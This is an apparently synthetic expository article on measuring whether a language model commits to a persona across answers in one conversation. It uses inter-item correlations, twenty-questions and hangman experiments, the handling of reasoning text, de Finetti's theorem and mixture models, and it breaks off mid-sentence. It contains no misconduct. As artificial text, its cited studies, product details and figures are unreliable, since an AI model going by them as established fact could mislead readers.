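# Testing whether a language model commits to a persona: correlation of answers within one conversation

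## What a split answer leaves open, and what one answer can pass to the next

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given the tokens so far, $w_1 \dots w_n$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes less probable tokens come up more often.

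A chatbot is this procedure inside a turn-taking program. The user types a message, the model continues the text until its reply is complete, and the user types again. The model retains nothing between replies. In *Demystifying the oracle*, a paper on teaching physics students how such systems work, Tufino (2026) points out that the client software provides the continuity by storing the dialogue and resending the relevant history with each request. Here, a *conversation* means one context window, from the first prompt to the last answer. A *fresh conversation* shares no text with earlier ones except a fixed prompt.

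### One question, two explanations

Suppose a researcher asks a model an identically worded yes/no question in 1,000 fresh conversations and gets 340 yeses and 660 noes. One possible explanation is the persona mixture hypothesis, which is that different conversations bring out different personas. This may happen because the training text came from a great many people and a model can imitate many of them. A persona here is a stable pattern of answer tendencies across many questions, such as one person would show, and the term doesn't imply an inner self. About a third of the conversations might follow a persona that always answers yes to this question, and the rest a persona that always answers no. Another possible explanation is within-persona randomness, where every conversation has the same persona but that persona has no settled answer to this question, so each reply is a fresh draw with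 a 34% chance of yes. This randomness is called noise if it is independent from question to question.

The count of yeses cannot separate these possibilities. If a share $\pi_k$ of conversations follows persona $k$, and persona $k$ answers yes with probability $p_k$, the expected share of yeses is $\sum_k \pi_k p_k$, and infinitely many combinations of $\pi$ and $p$ give 0.34. Running 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000 estimates this share more precisely but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Reading the probability of "yes" directly from the model doesn't help either, because sampling estimates that same number. Repeating the question within one conversation leaves the first answer in the text, so a model that merely repeats it will look as consistent as a person with a firm opinion.

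Asking the model many different questions (*items*) in each of many conversations can show whether split answers come from different personas or from noise. The test is to compute, for every pair of items, the correlation between the two answers across conversations, called the *inter-item correlation*. Answers that belong to the same persona will occur together more often than they would if they were independent if conversations follow different personas, but not if the splits are noise.

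### Only the text carries a choice forward

Let $c$ be the fixed prompt, $q_1$ and $q_2$ two items, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ their answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model draws the first answer from $P(A_1 \mid c, q_1)$ and the second from $P(A_2 \mid c, q_1, A_1, q_2)$. The first answer can affect the second only because it is now part of the text. This is self-conditioning, in which the model generates each answer from all the preceding text, including its own earlier answers.

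Now delete the first answer, together with any reasoning that led to it, before asking the second item. The second answer then comes from $P(A_2 \mid c, q_1, q_2)$, where $A_1$ does not occur. The two draws are independent, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A_1, A_2) = E[A_1 A_2] - E[A_1]\,E[A_2] = 0.$$

The correlation has to be zero, though estimates from a finite set of conversations will scatter around zero. This holds for any model, whatever personas its training may have made available.

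Two conversations with identical text also have identical activations, the many intermediate values a model computes between the text and the probabilities, so a choice hidden in the activations could not differ between them. The software that runs a model usually stores many of these values to avoid computing them twice, but they depend only on the model's weights and the text. If the stored values are deleted and the model is run over the same text again, it produces the same values, up to rounding. A model might well compute, before anyone asks, that 7 is the number to favour, but it will then favour 7 in every conversation with that text.

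The result depends on a fixed prompt and independent draws. If the prompt contains the date, the user's name or notes from earlier chats, and these vary between conversations, the two answers can correlate even with every earlier answer deleted, because both depend on what varies. The same can happen if a service sends some conversations to a different version of the model without disclosing it. The draws are not independent if the software reuses one random seed for both. A researcher who deletes the earlier answers and still finds a clear correlation has most likely found a fault of this sort, and should track it down before interpreting the main result.

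If a persona governs a conversation, it does so through the text, because the model has nowhere else to store it. The persona mixture therefore can't work by selecting a persona at random when the conversation opens, storing it out of sight, and using it for each answer.

### Twenty questions with no object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the point with a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. Suppose a chatbot is the first player and is told to think of an object without naming it. A human player would settle on one object, but the chatbot generates each answer as it is asked, keeping it consistent with the answers already given. A set of objects remains compatible with the transcript, and each new answer shrinks that set.

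The evidence is in the ending. If the guesser gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the guesser then has the software regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. An object fixed at the start of the game would have come back both times. Shanahan and colleagues extend this to character. On their account a dialogue agent "does not commit to playing a single, well defined role in advance"; it has a distribution over characters, and the dialogue narrows the distribution as it goes. (They were writing mainly about base models, before the further training that gives commercial chatbots a house personality. The house personality presumably makes the distribution narrower to begin with. It does not add a place to store a choice.)

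Tufino built a version of the game that students can rewind. It allows ten questions about a physical object, and its prompt tells the model that it is thinking of an object but doesn't specify one. In the game he reports, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made and the second question was whether it was relatively small. Sixteen draws from the same history gave 14 yeses and 2 noes. The original game had continued from a yes and ended at a lamp. When the player continued from one of the noes, the model answered that the object was not fixed in place, that it transported people and that it had four wheels, and the game ended at a car. This is only one game, so the 14 to 2 split is little evidence of how often such forks occur in general. But within each branch the answers fit one object, even though there was no object when the branch began.

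### Experiments on targets nobody wrote down

Several groups have since measured this. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard acknowledgement that the model had thought of a number, they asked one question per trial, such as "Is it 1?", and ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model had one definite number in every trial and answered honestly, its rates of yes for the ten numbers would add up to 1. The sum was below 0.05 for eleven of the 17 models, and exactly zero for seven of those, which never answered yes to any number.

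A few models had sums near 1, including Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. But when Huang and colleagues changed the range for that version of GPT-4o, the sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.08 for the numbers 1 to 20, so its value near 1 for the numbers 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence. Each trial also uses only one answer, so a model with no hidden number could pass by saying yes to each candidate at the right rate. The sum can therefore refute a hidden choice but cannot establish one, for much the same reason that a 34/66 split cannot establish a mixture.

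Their second game does use many answers per conversation. Two models had to keep an object in mind and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200, after about 75. Huang and colleagues take the contradictions as a sign that the models had no object in mind. I think the data support this less firmly than the number game does.

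GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 trials when the experimenters named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so a good part of the failure is plain error in comparing things. But answers also stayed compatible with one another for dozens of questions with only the transcript connecting them, and this finding is more useful for the question of personas.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked whether a model's supposed secret choice changed from turn to turn. They gave the model a list of ten items, either numbers between 0 and 99 or entities of various kinds, indexed from 0 to 9, and told it to secretly choose one as its target. A second model then asked yes/no questions. After every turn, the experimenters made a copy of the dialogue and used it to ask the first model for its target's index, which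 kept the reply out of the main game. The drift rate is the number of times this reply changed, divided by the number of turns. Another model checked the finished dialogues for contradictions among the yes/no answers.

| Model answering, in the tests by Luo and colleagues | Drift rate, numbers | Dialogues with a contradiction, numbers | Drift rate, entities | Dialogues with a contradiction, entities |
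|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

(The paper's formula for the contradiction measure counts dialogues *without* a violation, but its discussion treats high values as bad, and the table above follows the discussion.)

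The most striking row is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. In the number game, the target it named changed at every turn, but the judge found no contradiction in its answers. Random sampling is a poor explanation, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which was not possible for some of the reasoning variants. The text did change between probes, growing by a question and an answer each time.

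They also tried to train Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct not to drift, using 1,009 dialogues. Penalising any movement away from the first probe's probabilities cut drift in the number game from 37% to 14%, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction. Ordinary training on the probe replies cut the share of dialogues with contradictions from 100% to 14% but left drift at 32%. Naming the same target each time and giving consistent answers are evidently separate skills. The steadier model may not have acquired a hidden store. It could have learned to choose based on the list in the prompt, which would again be a constant leaning.

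### Reasoning text, kept or dropped

Shanahan and colleagues note in passing that the agent could easily close the gap by writing the object down in a monologue that the user does not see. Many current models, called reasoning models, write such a monologue before each reply. For this test, it is text like any other. A choice recorded there can steer every later answer if the monologue remains in the context, but is lost if the software removes it.

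Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues measured the difference in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). A model hosts a game of hangman while a simple program guesses letters for four turns. The experimenters then copy the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they ask for the secret word, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular candidate. There are five candidates, including the word revealed in the first branch, and all fit the letters so far. To pass, the model must affirm the word it revealed and deny the rest, without having given the word away earlier. No branch contains another branch's answer, so only the shared history can make the replies agree.

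The four models tested (two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3) passed 2% to 12% of 50 runs when their reasoning was discarded after each turn, and 82% to 98% when all of it was kept. The results were less clear on a second task, in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. Pass rates there were 2% to 26% without the earlier reasoning and 16% to 82% with it. Qwen3 32B did worst and tended to name the illness in its replies.

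Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model working from the public transcript alone must fail. Suppose two words are still compatible with the transcript but require different replies to the next guess. The model's single distribution over replies cannot give the correct reply with certainty for both words. The proof leaves an exception for a model that uses the same word in every game, which could stay consistent without writing anything down because its weights would supply the word.

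Reasoning within a single reply can have a similar effect. In a third task from Huang and colleagues, the user asks the model to choose four secret numbers, then dictates a series of shuffles and removals designed so that the last number left must equal one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 got this right in 4 of 150 trials when it answered directly and in 48 when it reasoned step by step first. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right in all 150. Likewise, when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one reply, any reasoning comes before the answers and can shape all of them.

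Whether earlier reasoning is kept from turn to turn depends on the provider and the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building with extended thinking*, the software removes earlier reasoning for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and keeps it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 on. A later list from Anthropic adds Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable 5 series to those that keep it. Putting the same items one after another to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on therefore tests different things. With Sonnet 4.5, only the visible answers can link one item to the next, while with Opus 4.5, earlier reasoning that the researcher may never see in full can link them too.

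The newest models also restrict the deletion check. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request fails with an error if it alters earlier messages and sends back reasoning produced after them, unless the developer opts to have the affected reasoning dropped. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Dropping is the right option for a researcher who wants the earlier answers gone, because reasoning left in place might repeat them. A run meant to keep its reasoning can still lose some if a service hands the conversation to another model partway through, because Anthropic drops any reasoning the new model cannot read.

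### What commitment can mean

If there is no secret choice at the start, it may seem that a model cannot commit to a persona at all. But a choice at the start is not necessary for the answers to come out exactly as if there had been one. Take a population of personas, with persona $k$ making up a share $P(k)$, and suppose that each persona's answers are independent of one another once the persona is given. A good predictor who has seen the first answer will revise the odds on who is speaking and predict the second answer accordingly:

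$$P(a_2 \mid a_1) = \sum_k P(k \mid a_1)\, P(a_2 \mid k).$$

Multiply by the probability of the first answer and the result is

$$P(a_1, a_2) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(a_1 \mid k)\, P(a_2 \mid k),$$

which is also the distribution one gets by picking a persona first and letting it answer both items. The same algebra goes through for any number of items. So a model that draws its first answer from the whole population, and then keeps predicting what the author of the text so far would answer, produces the same data as a model with a persona fixed in advance. No statistic computed from the answers can tell the two apart.

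Commitment, then, has to be a property of the answers taken together. All the answers within a conversation must fit one persona, including those that earlier answers do not imply. This last condition separates a persona from the object in twenty questions. Once players know that the object has four wheels and carries people, they can infer many of the other answers from what cars are like. Enjoying parties, however, does not logically settle whether someone keeps a tidy desk. If those two answers are still correlated across conversations, a persona could explain the correlation.

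On this definition, a conversation can show commitment even if it could have gone another way. Regenerating the first answer may produce a different persona, but regenerating the fortieth, with the first 39 in place, should still produce a reply that suits the persona they describe. Earlier text can also influence later answers in much cruder ways, such as by leading the model to choose the same letter again or agree with whatever the last answer asserted. A positive correlation shows that earlier text affected later answers, but whether a persona was responsible depends on which answers correlate, and on whether they still do when those habits would work against the correlation.

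## What personas, noise, copying and alternation each predict

Suppose that 30% of conversations follow persona A, which answers yes to every item with probability 0.9, and that the other 70% follow persona B, which answers yes with probability 0.1. The expected share of yeses is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

Noise with a 34% chance of yes gives the same rate. The two explanations part ways at the second answer.

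### From two answers to ten

Persona A answers yes to both of two items with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and persona B does so with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Across all conversations, the chance of two yeses is therefore $0.3 \times 0.81 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.25$. Independent answers would give $0.34^2 = 0.116$. The difference, 0.134, is the covariance. For two personas with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, it is always

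$$\pi(1-\pi)(p_A - p_B)^2 = 0.21 \times 0.64 = 0.134.$$

Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single answer, $0.34 \times 0.66 = 0.224$, gives an inter-item correlation of 0.60. After a yes, the chance that the next answer is also yes is $0.25/0.34 = 0.735$. After a no, the chance of a yes is $0.09/0.66 = 0.136$. Under noise, the chance of a yes is 0.34 after either answer.

Squaring 0.9 and 0.1 was legitimate only because of local independence, the assumption that answers are independent of one another given the persona. Survey researchers make the same assumption when they explain questionnaire answers by a hidden trait or class. To see what it contributes, let $X_i$ be the answer to item $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), $K$ the persona, and $p_{K,i}$ that persona's chance of answering yes. Then

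$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(p_{K,i},\, p_{K,j}) + E[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j \mid K)].$$

The first term comes from differences between personas. The second comes from anything that links the two answers within one persona, so it is zero under local independence. If the two items are near-paraphrases, or if the model copies its last answer, the second term is positive, and a researcher who ignores it will then overestimate how much of the correlation comes from personas.

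Differences accumulate over a longer questionnaire. With ten items, both explanations predict 3.4 yeses per conversation on average. The variance of the count is the sum of ten variances and 90 covariances:

$$10 \times 0.2244 + 90 \times 0.1344 = 14.3.$$

Under noise, the covariances are zero and the variance is 2.24. Noise produces three or four yeses in 49% of conversations. The mixture of two personas does so in only 5%, because almost every conversation under it has either very few yeses or very many. Eight or more yeses occur in 28% of conversations under the mixture and in 0.4% under noise.

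These numbers depend heavily on how much the personas differ. If A answered yes with probability 0.48 and B with probability 0.28, the yes rate would still be 0.34, but the correlation would fall to 0.04 and the variance of the count to 3.0. A correlation close to zero is therefore evidence against a mixture of personas that differ sharply on these items, but the model could still be mixing personas that nearly agree on them.

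### Drawing a persona or inferring one

As the previous section showed, a model that infers a persona from its own answers can produce the same data as one with a persona fixed in advance. In the example, a program could do this by tracking only the odds on who is speaking. The odds on A start at 3 to 7. A yes is nine times as likely from A as from B, so each yes multiplies the odds by nine, and each no divides them by nine.

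After one yes, the odds of A are 27 to 7, a 79% chance. The program then answers yes with probability $0.794 \times 0.9 + 0.206 \times 0.1 \approx 0.735$, exactly the same as for personas drawn in advance. After two yeses, the chance of A is 97% and the program answers yes with probability 0.878. After one yes and one no, the odds return to 3 to 7 and the probability of yes to 0.34.

The two methods also give the same probability for longer sequences. The program produces yes, yes, no with probability $0.34 \times 0.735 \times 0.122 = 0.031$. Drawing the persona first gives $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, which is also 0.031. We therefore cannot tell from a correlation of 0.60 when the model committed to a persona.

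Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, prove the general version. If a model's predictions do not depend on the order of earlier answers, generating answers one after another is equivalent to drawing the hidden variable from its distribution and then generating answers from it. They call the observation tautological and credit it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. In one of their examples, a system that has read some of a patient's answers to a psychiatric questionnaire can generate the remaining answers many times, and the variation among those continuations measures the system's uncertainty about the patient's state of mind.

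Training somewhat favours models that work like the odds-tracking program. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on artificial sequences. A hidden source, drawn at random for each sequence, generates its symbols. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss on such data averages the predictions of all possible sources, weighting each source by its probability given the symbols so far. This holds exactly only with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation.

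Text from the internet loosely resembles such data, because each document has an author and a subject that the model is never given directly. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this inference inside networks. They generated 10,000 documents from five artificial topics, trained a small transformer on them, and fitted a linear classifier to the transformer's internal values. The classifier identified a document's main topic 83% of the time in the easiest setting, compared with 87% for a statistical model designed for this kind of data. They found comparable information about topics in GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which were trained on natural text. The result makes it plausible that language models also infer a hidden author, but the study did not measure this, and a topic is much simpler than a persona.

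### Correlation by distance

Copying can produce the same probabilities for neighbouring answers as two personas. Suppose a model repeats its last answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise draws a fresh one with a 34% chance of yes. The chance of a yes is then $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.34 = 0.736$ after a yes and $0.4 \times 0.34 = 0.136$ after a no. Someone who looked only at adjacent answers would mistakenly conclude that the model has two personas.

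The persona mixture and copying predict different correlations for answers that are further apart. The distance between two answers is the number of steps from one to the other, so neighbours are at distance 1. Under the persona mixture, every pair of answers shares the same persona, so the correlation is 0.60 at every distance. Under copying, two answers are linked only through the answers between them, so the correlation at distance $d$ is $0.6^d$, which gives 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13 at the first four distances and 0.01 by distance 9.

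Alternation, the tendency to avoid answers already given, instead makes neighbouring answers negatively correlated. For example, if the chance of yes is 0.142 after a yes and 0.442 after a no, the overall yes rate stays at 34% and neighbouring answers correlate at −0.30. Answers at distance 2 have a slightly positive correlation, because switching twice returns to the first answer.

| Process, each with a yes rate of 34% | Correlation at distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 9 | Variance of the yes count, ten items |
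|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two personas | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 14.3 |
| Independent noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Copying the last answer | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 7.3 |
| Avoiding the last answer | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Copying a random earlier answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 14.4 |

Real conversations may well combine these processes. If personas A and B each also repeated their last answer 60% of the time, the correlations would be 0.84, 0.74 and 0.69 at the first three distances and would level off at 0.60. The within-persona term of the covariance formula produces the part that decays, and the between-persona term produces the 0.60 that remains. A researcher who sees such a curve can estimate the personas' contribution from the level where it flattens, but the questionnaire must be long enough to reach that level.

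A habit of repeating oneself could also belong to a persona. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, each hidden source is a table giving the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one, so some sources tend to repeat symbols and others tend to switch. A transformer trained on these sequences infers which table is being used. Although the source is a hidden variable, local independence fails because each symbol depends on the previous one even when the source is known.

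The last row of the table shows that a model described without a persona can still produce a flat profile. With $n$ earlier answers, this model copies one of them, picked at random, with probability $n/(n + 2/3)$, and otherwise draws a new answer. The chance of copying is again 60% for the second answer, and it rises to 93% by the tenth. The correlation is 0.60 for every pair of answers, however far apart. Whether the model really has no persona depends on a theorem.

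### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of answers is *exchangeable* if reordering it never changes its probability:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$. In the two-persona example, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many yeses it contains, so the sequence is exchangeable. Copying the last answer breaks the rule. Under that process, yes, yes, no has probability $0.34 \times 0.736 \times 0.264 = 0.066$, while yes, no, yes has probability $0.34 \times 0.264 \times 0.136 = 0.012$.

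De Finetti's theorem is the converse. Any exchangeable sequence of yeses and noes that could go on forever is a mixture: there is some hidden quantity $\theta$, the chance of yes, such that the answers are independent draws given $\theta$. In formula form,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \theta^{x_i}(1-\theta)^{1-x_i}\, \pi(d\theta),$$

where $\pi$ describes how $\theta$ varies from one conversation to the next. It follows that the covariance between any two answers equals the variance of $\theta$. A variance cannot be negative, so an unlimited exchangeable sequence cannot have negative correlations, and a clear negative correlation between repeats of one item rules out a mixture of steady personas as the whole explanation.

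The word "unlimited" matters because exchangeable sequences with a fixed number of answers $n$ can have a correlation as low as $-1/(n-1)$. A model that always gave exactly three yeses among ten answers, in random order, would reach this limit, with a correlation of −0.11 between every pair. It could not continue this pattern indefinitely, because after the third yes every remaining answer must be no.

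Copying a random earlier answer satisfies the theorem's conditions, so it is mathematically identical to a population of personas whose chances of yes range continuously from 0 to 1 and are mostly near the two ends. No amount of data from one repeated item could distinguish the two. That requires items that differ in meaning, because a persona's answers should change with the meaning while a copied answer stays the same.

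Testing exchangeability directly would mean comparing the probabilities of enormous numbers of reorderings, so researchers usually test a weaker consequence. This is the martingale property, under which the model's current prediction equals the average of its future predictions. In the two-persona example, the chance of a yes after one yes is 0.735. Another yes would raise that chance to 0.878 and a no would lower it to 0.34, so the weighted average is $0.735 \times 0.878 + 0.265 \times 0.34 = 0.735$. The model's own answers add no outside information, so they should not shift its predictions in any foreseeable direction.

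Passing this test does not establish a mixture, because the martingale property does not imply exchangeability, as *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves. Suppose the chance of yes is 50% for the first answer, then 70% for every later answer if the first was yes and 30% if it was no. On average the prediction never drifts, but the order of answers matters, since yes, yes, no has probability 0.105 and no, yes, yes has probability 0.045. The first answer correlates at 0.40 with every later one, while the later answers correlate at only 0.16 with each other. A model anchored to its first answer could thus pass a martingale test, and a researcher would detect this only by comparing correlations at different positions.

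### What tests on language models found

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran martingale tests on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the simplest task, a model read 50 outcomes of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then generated further outcomes. Falck and colleagues compared two statistics with the range that an ideal Bayesian predictor would produce. One measured whether the average outcome drifted along the generated sequence, and the other measured whether the covariance between outcomes changed with the distance between them, which is the profile described above.

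Most models stayed within the ideal range when they generated 25 outcomes, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 outcomes. On draws from a bell curve, every model departed clearly in the main setting except GPT-3.5, which did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an ordinary-language task about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from context is not Bayesian.

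Their discussion suggests why long sequences are harder. If a model has a chance $p$ of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. When $p$ is 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. In the same way, a model that is following a persona has many chances to leave it during a long questionnaire.

In a later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) dispute how much the violations matter. They accept that reordering the examples in a prompt changes a model's next prediction, so exact exchangeability fails. They blended each prediction with 1% uniform guessing, then compared it with the ideal Bayesian one. After 256 random zeros and ones, predictions from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 were worse than the ideal by 0.020 bits per symbol, and those from the 14-billion-parameter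 version by 0.011 bits. For scale, a fair coin flip carries one bit. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to the running frequency of each symbol, especially when the model had seen few examples.

The two results are compatible. Chlon and colleagues scored a single prediction after data from an outside source, whereas Falck and colleagues let each model build on its own output, where small errors can compound. A persona test also has the model build on its own output, so its order effects are likely to be larger than 0.02 bits.

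Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, came closer to questionnaire conditions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. First showing the model five separately sampled answers removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

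The drop in Llama's accuracy deserves more attention than the drift. In the accuracy table, Llama answered 78% of the common-sense questions correctly when asked once in the ordinary way, but 50% when it had to produce a run of answers. The five sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The instruction to answer repeatedly came with a sample output of mixed letters, and it apparently changed the task from answering a question to writing a plausible list of letters, so correlations measured under it would describe how the model writes lists.

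### Repeating one item and asking different ones

All the tests just described use repeated draws of one kind, which would naturally be expected to be exchangeable. They cannot test for a persona, which is a pattern across many items. Suppose a model forms a new leaning on each item in each conversation, towards yes 30% of the time and towards no 70% of the time, independently of its other leanings. It then gives the answer it leans towards with probability 0.9. Repeats of any one item would correlate at 0.60, as in the two-persona example, but answers to different items would not correlate. The model would keep the same opinions throughout a conversation, but those opinions would not form a persona.

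With different items, a persona's chance of yes varies from item to item, and the flat profile needs restating. Suppose that the two personas have these chances of agreeing with three statements:

| Statement | Persona A | Persona B | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy parties | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| I keep a tidy desk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| I would rather spend the evening alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

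If $d_i$ is the difference between A's chance and B's chance on item $i$, the covariance between items $i$ and $j$ is $0.21\, d_i d_j$. Enjoying parties and keeping a tidy desk correlate at only 0.14, because the personas barely differ on desks. Enjoying parties and preferring an evening alone correlate at −0.60. A persona mixture can therefore produce negative correlations between different items. De Finetti's theorem does not rule these out, because it applies only to interchangeable answers.

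Under a mixture of personas, the sign and size of the correlation between two items depend on what the items mean, not on how far apart they are. The statement about spending evenings alone is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreeing with it indicates the opposite of agreeing with the others. A model that copied its last answer would tend to give the first and third statements the same answer when they were adjacent, producing a positive correlation where the personas produce a negative one.

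Order should make no difference either. If the researcher reshuffles the items for each conversation, a persona mixture predicts that the sequence of question-and-answer pairs is exchangeable. Ye and Namkoong also apply exchangeability to question-and-answer pairs. A distance profile can be interpreted only if the items are shuffled this way. In a fixed order, items on similar subjects often sit next to each other, so a correlation that declines with distance could reflect the layout of the questionnaire.

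Two personas also impose a pattern on the correlations as a whole. Since every covariance is 0.21 times a product of two differences, any four items must satisfy

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{12}\operatorname{Cov}_{34} = \operatorname{Cov}_{13}\operatorname{Cov}_{24} = \operatorname{Cov}_{14}\operatorname{Cov}_{23}.$$

If these products clearly differ, the data need a third persona, or some dependence within a persona, such as copying.

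### Too many personas

Adding personas whenever the fit is poor is a problem, because enough personas can fit any data. Ten yes/no items have 1,024 possible answer patterns, so one could fit any distribution with 1,024 personas, each always giving a different pattern. But 512 are enough if each persona has fixed answers to the first nine items and its own probability of answering yes to the tenth. There are $2^9 = 512$ ways to fix nine answers, and by choosing the personas' shares and their probabilities on the tenth item, one can reproduce any distribution over the ten answers while preserving local independence (answers are independent given the persona).

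Some data on ten yes/no items require 512 personas. Suppose that a model always gives an even number of yeses, with all such patterns equally likely. A persona with any uncertainty about a single item would sometimes produce an odd number, so each persona must give fixed answers, and it takes 512 of them to cover the 512 even patterns. *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* (2010) proves that $q^{N-1}$ personas are enough for every distribution over $N$ items with $q$ options each, and that no smaller number is enough when $q$ is a prime power, as 2, 3, 4 and 5 are. For ten five-point rating scales, $q^{N-1}$ is nearly two million.

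A mixture of personas that can fit every possible distribution of ten yes/no answers needs at least 5,631 numbers, by the formula $2^{n-1}(n+1) - 1$ in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (2012). Listing the probability of each answer pattern directly takes only 1,023, one for each pattern except the last. The claim that *some* mixture of personas fits the answers is therefore uninformative, because it would also be true of answers produced by noise, copying or alternation.

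Even a small number of personas can fit answers that come from strict alternation. Suppose a model answers yes, no, yes, no in half of its conversations and no, yes, no, yes in the other half. If the items always come in the same order, two personas fit these answers perfectly: one says yes to the odd-numbered items and the other says yes to the even-numbered ones. If the order changes with each conversation, the answer to an item depends on its position, and two personas with stable views on each item no longer fit.

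The hypothesis is restrictive when there are few personas and the items are shuffled. With two personas and ten items, it has 21 adjustable numbers: ten chances of yes for each persona and the share of conversations with the first persona. The data supply 1,023 independent frequencies of answer patterns, so many possible results would contradict the hypothesis. Adding personas narrows this gap to one number at 93 personas and closes it at 94.

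When a mixture has few personas, the data can also identify them. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) shows that $2k-1$ yes/no items are enough to recover $k$ personas essentially uniquely, provided that every two personas differ clearly on each item. For example, three items are enough for two personas, and nine for five. These are minimums, and they require very good estimates of how often each combination of answers occurs. The required precision rises steeply with the number of personas, and faster the more alike they are. With two personas and three items, the mixture has seven adjustable numbers and the data supply seven, so no data are left over to test whether the mixture fits.

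The remaining safeguard is to fit the personas to some conversations and use them to predict answers in others. Suppose the two personas of the main example generate 1,000 conversations of ten items each. The 512-persona model sorts these by their first nine answers, which leaves an average of about two conversations per persona for predicting the tenth. Many of its predictions would rest on one conversation or none. The two-persona model fits its 21 numbers to all 1,000 conversations, and nine answers are nearly always enough to identify the persona. It would predict the tenth answer correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 66% for always guessing no.

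"Few personas" here means few adjustable numbers. A language model's personas might differ by degree, as people do in sociability, and then no short list of types would describe them well. A statistical model with a single trait that varies continuously between conversations, and that affects each item more or less strongly, needs only about two numbers per item. It is as easy to refute as a model with two personas, and a researcher can test both by how well they predict answers that were not used to fit them.

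## Choosing the questions and the way they are asked

An item that a model answers the same way in every conversation cannot correlate with anything, because its answers have no variance. The researcher should first ask each candidate item alone in a few hundred fresh conversations and keep the ones that get mixed answers. With 200 conversations, an estimated yes rate of 34% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to choose items.

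Very lopsided items are nearly as useless as constant ones. If two items have yes rates $p_1 < p_2$, the largest correlation they can have is

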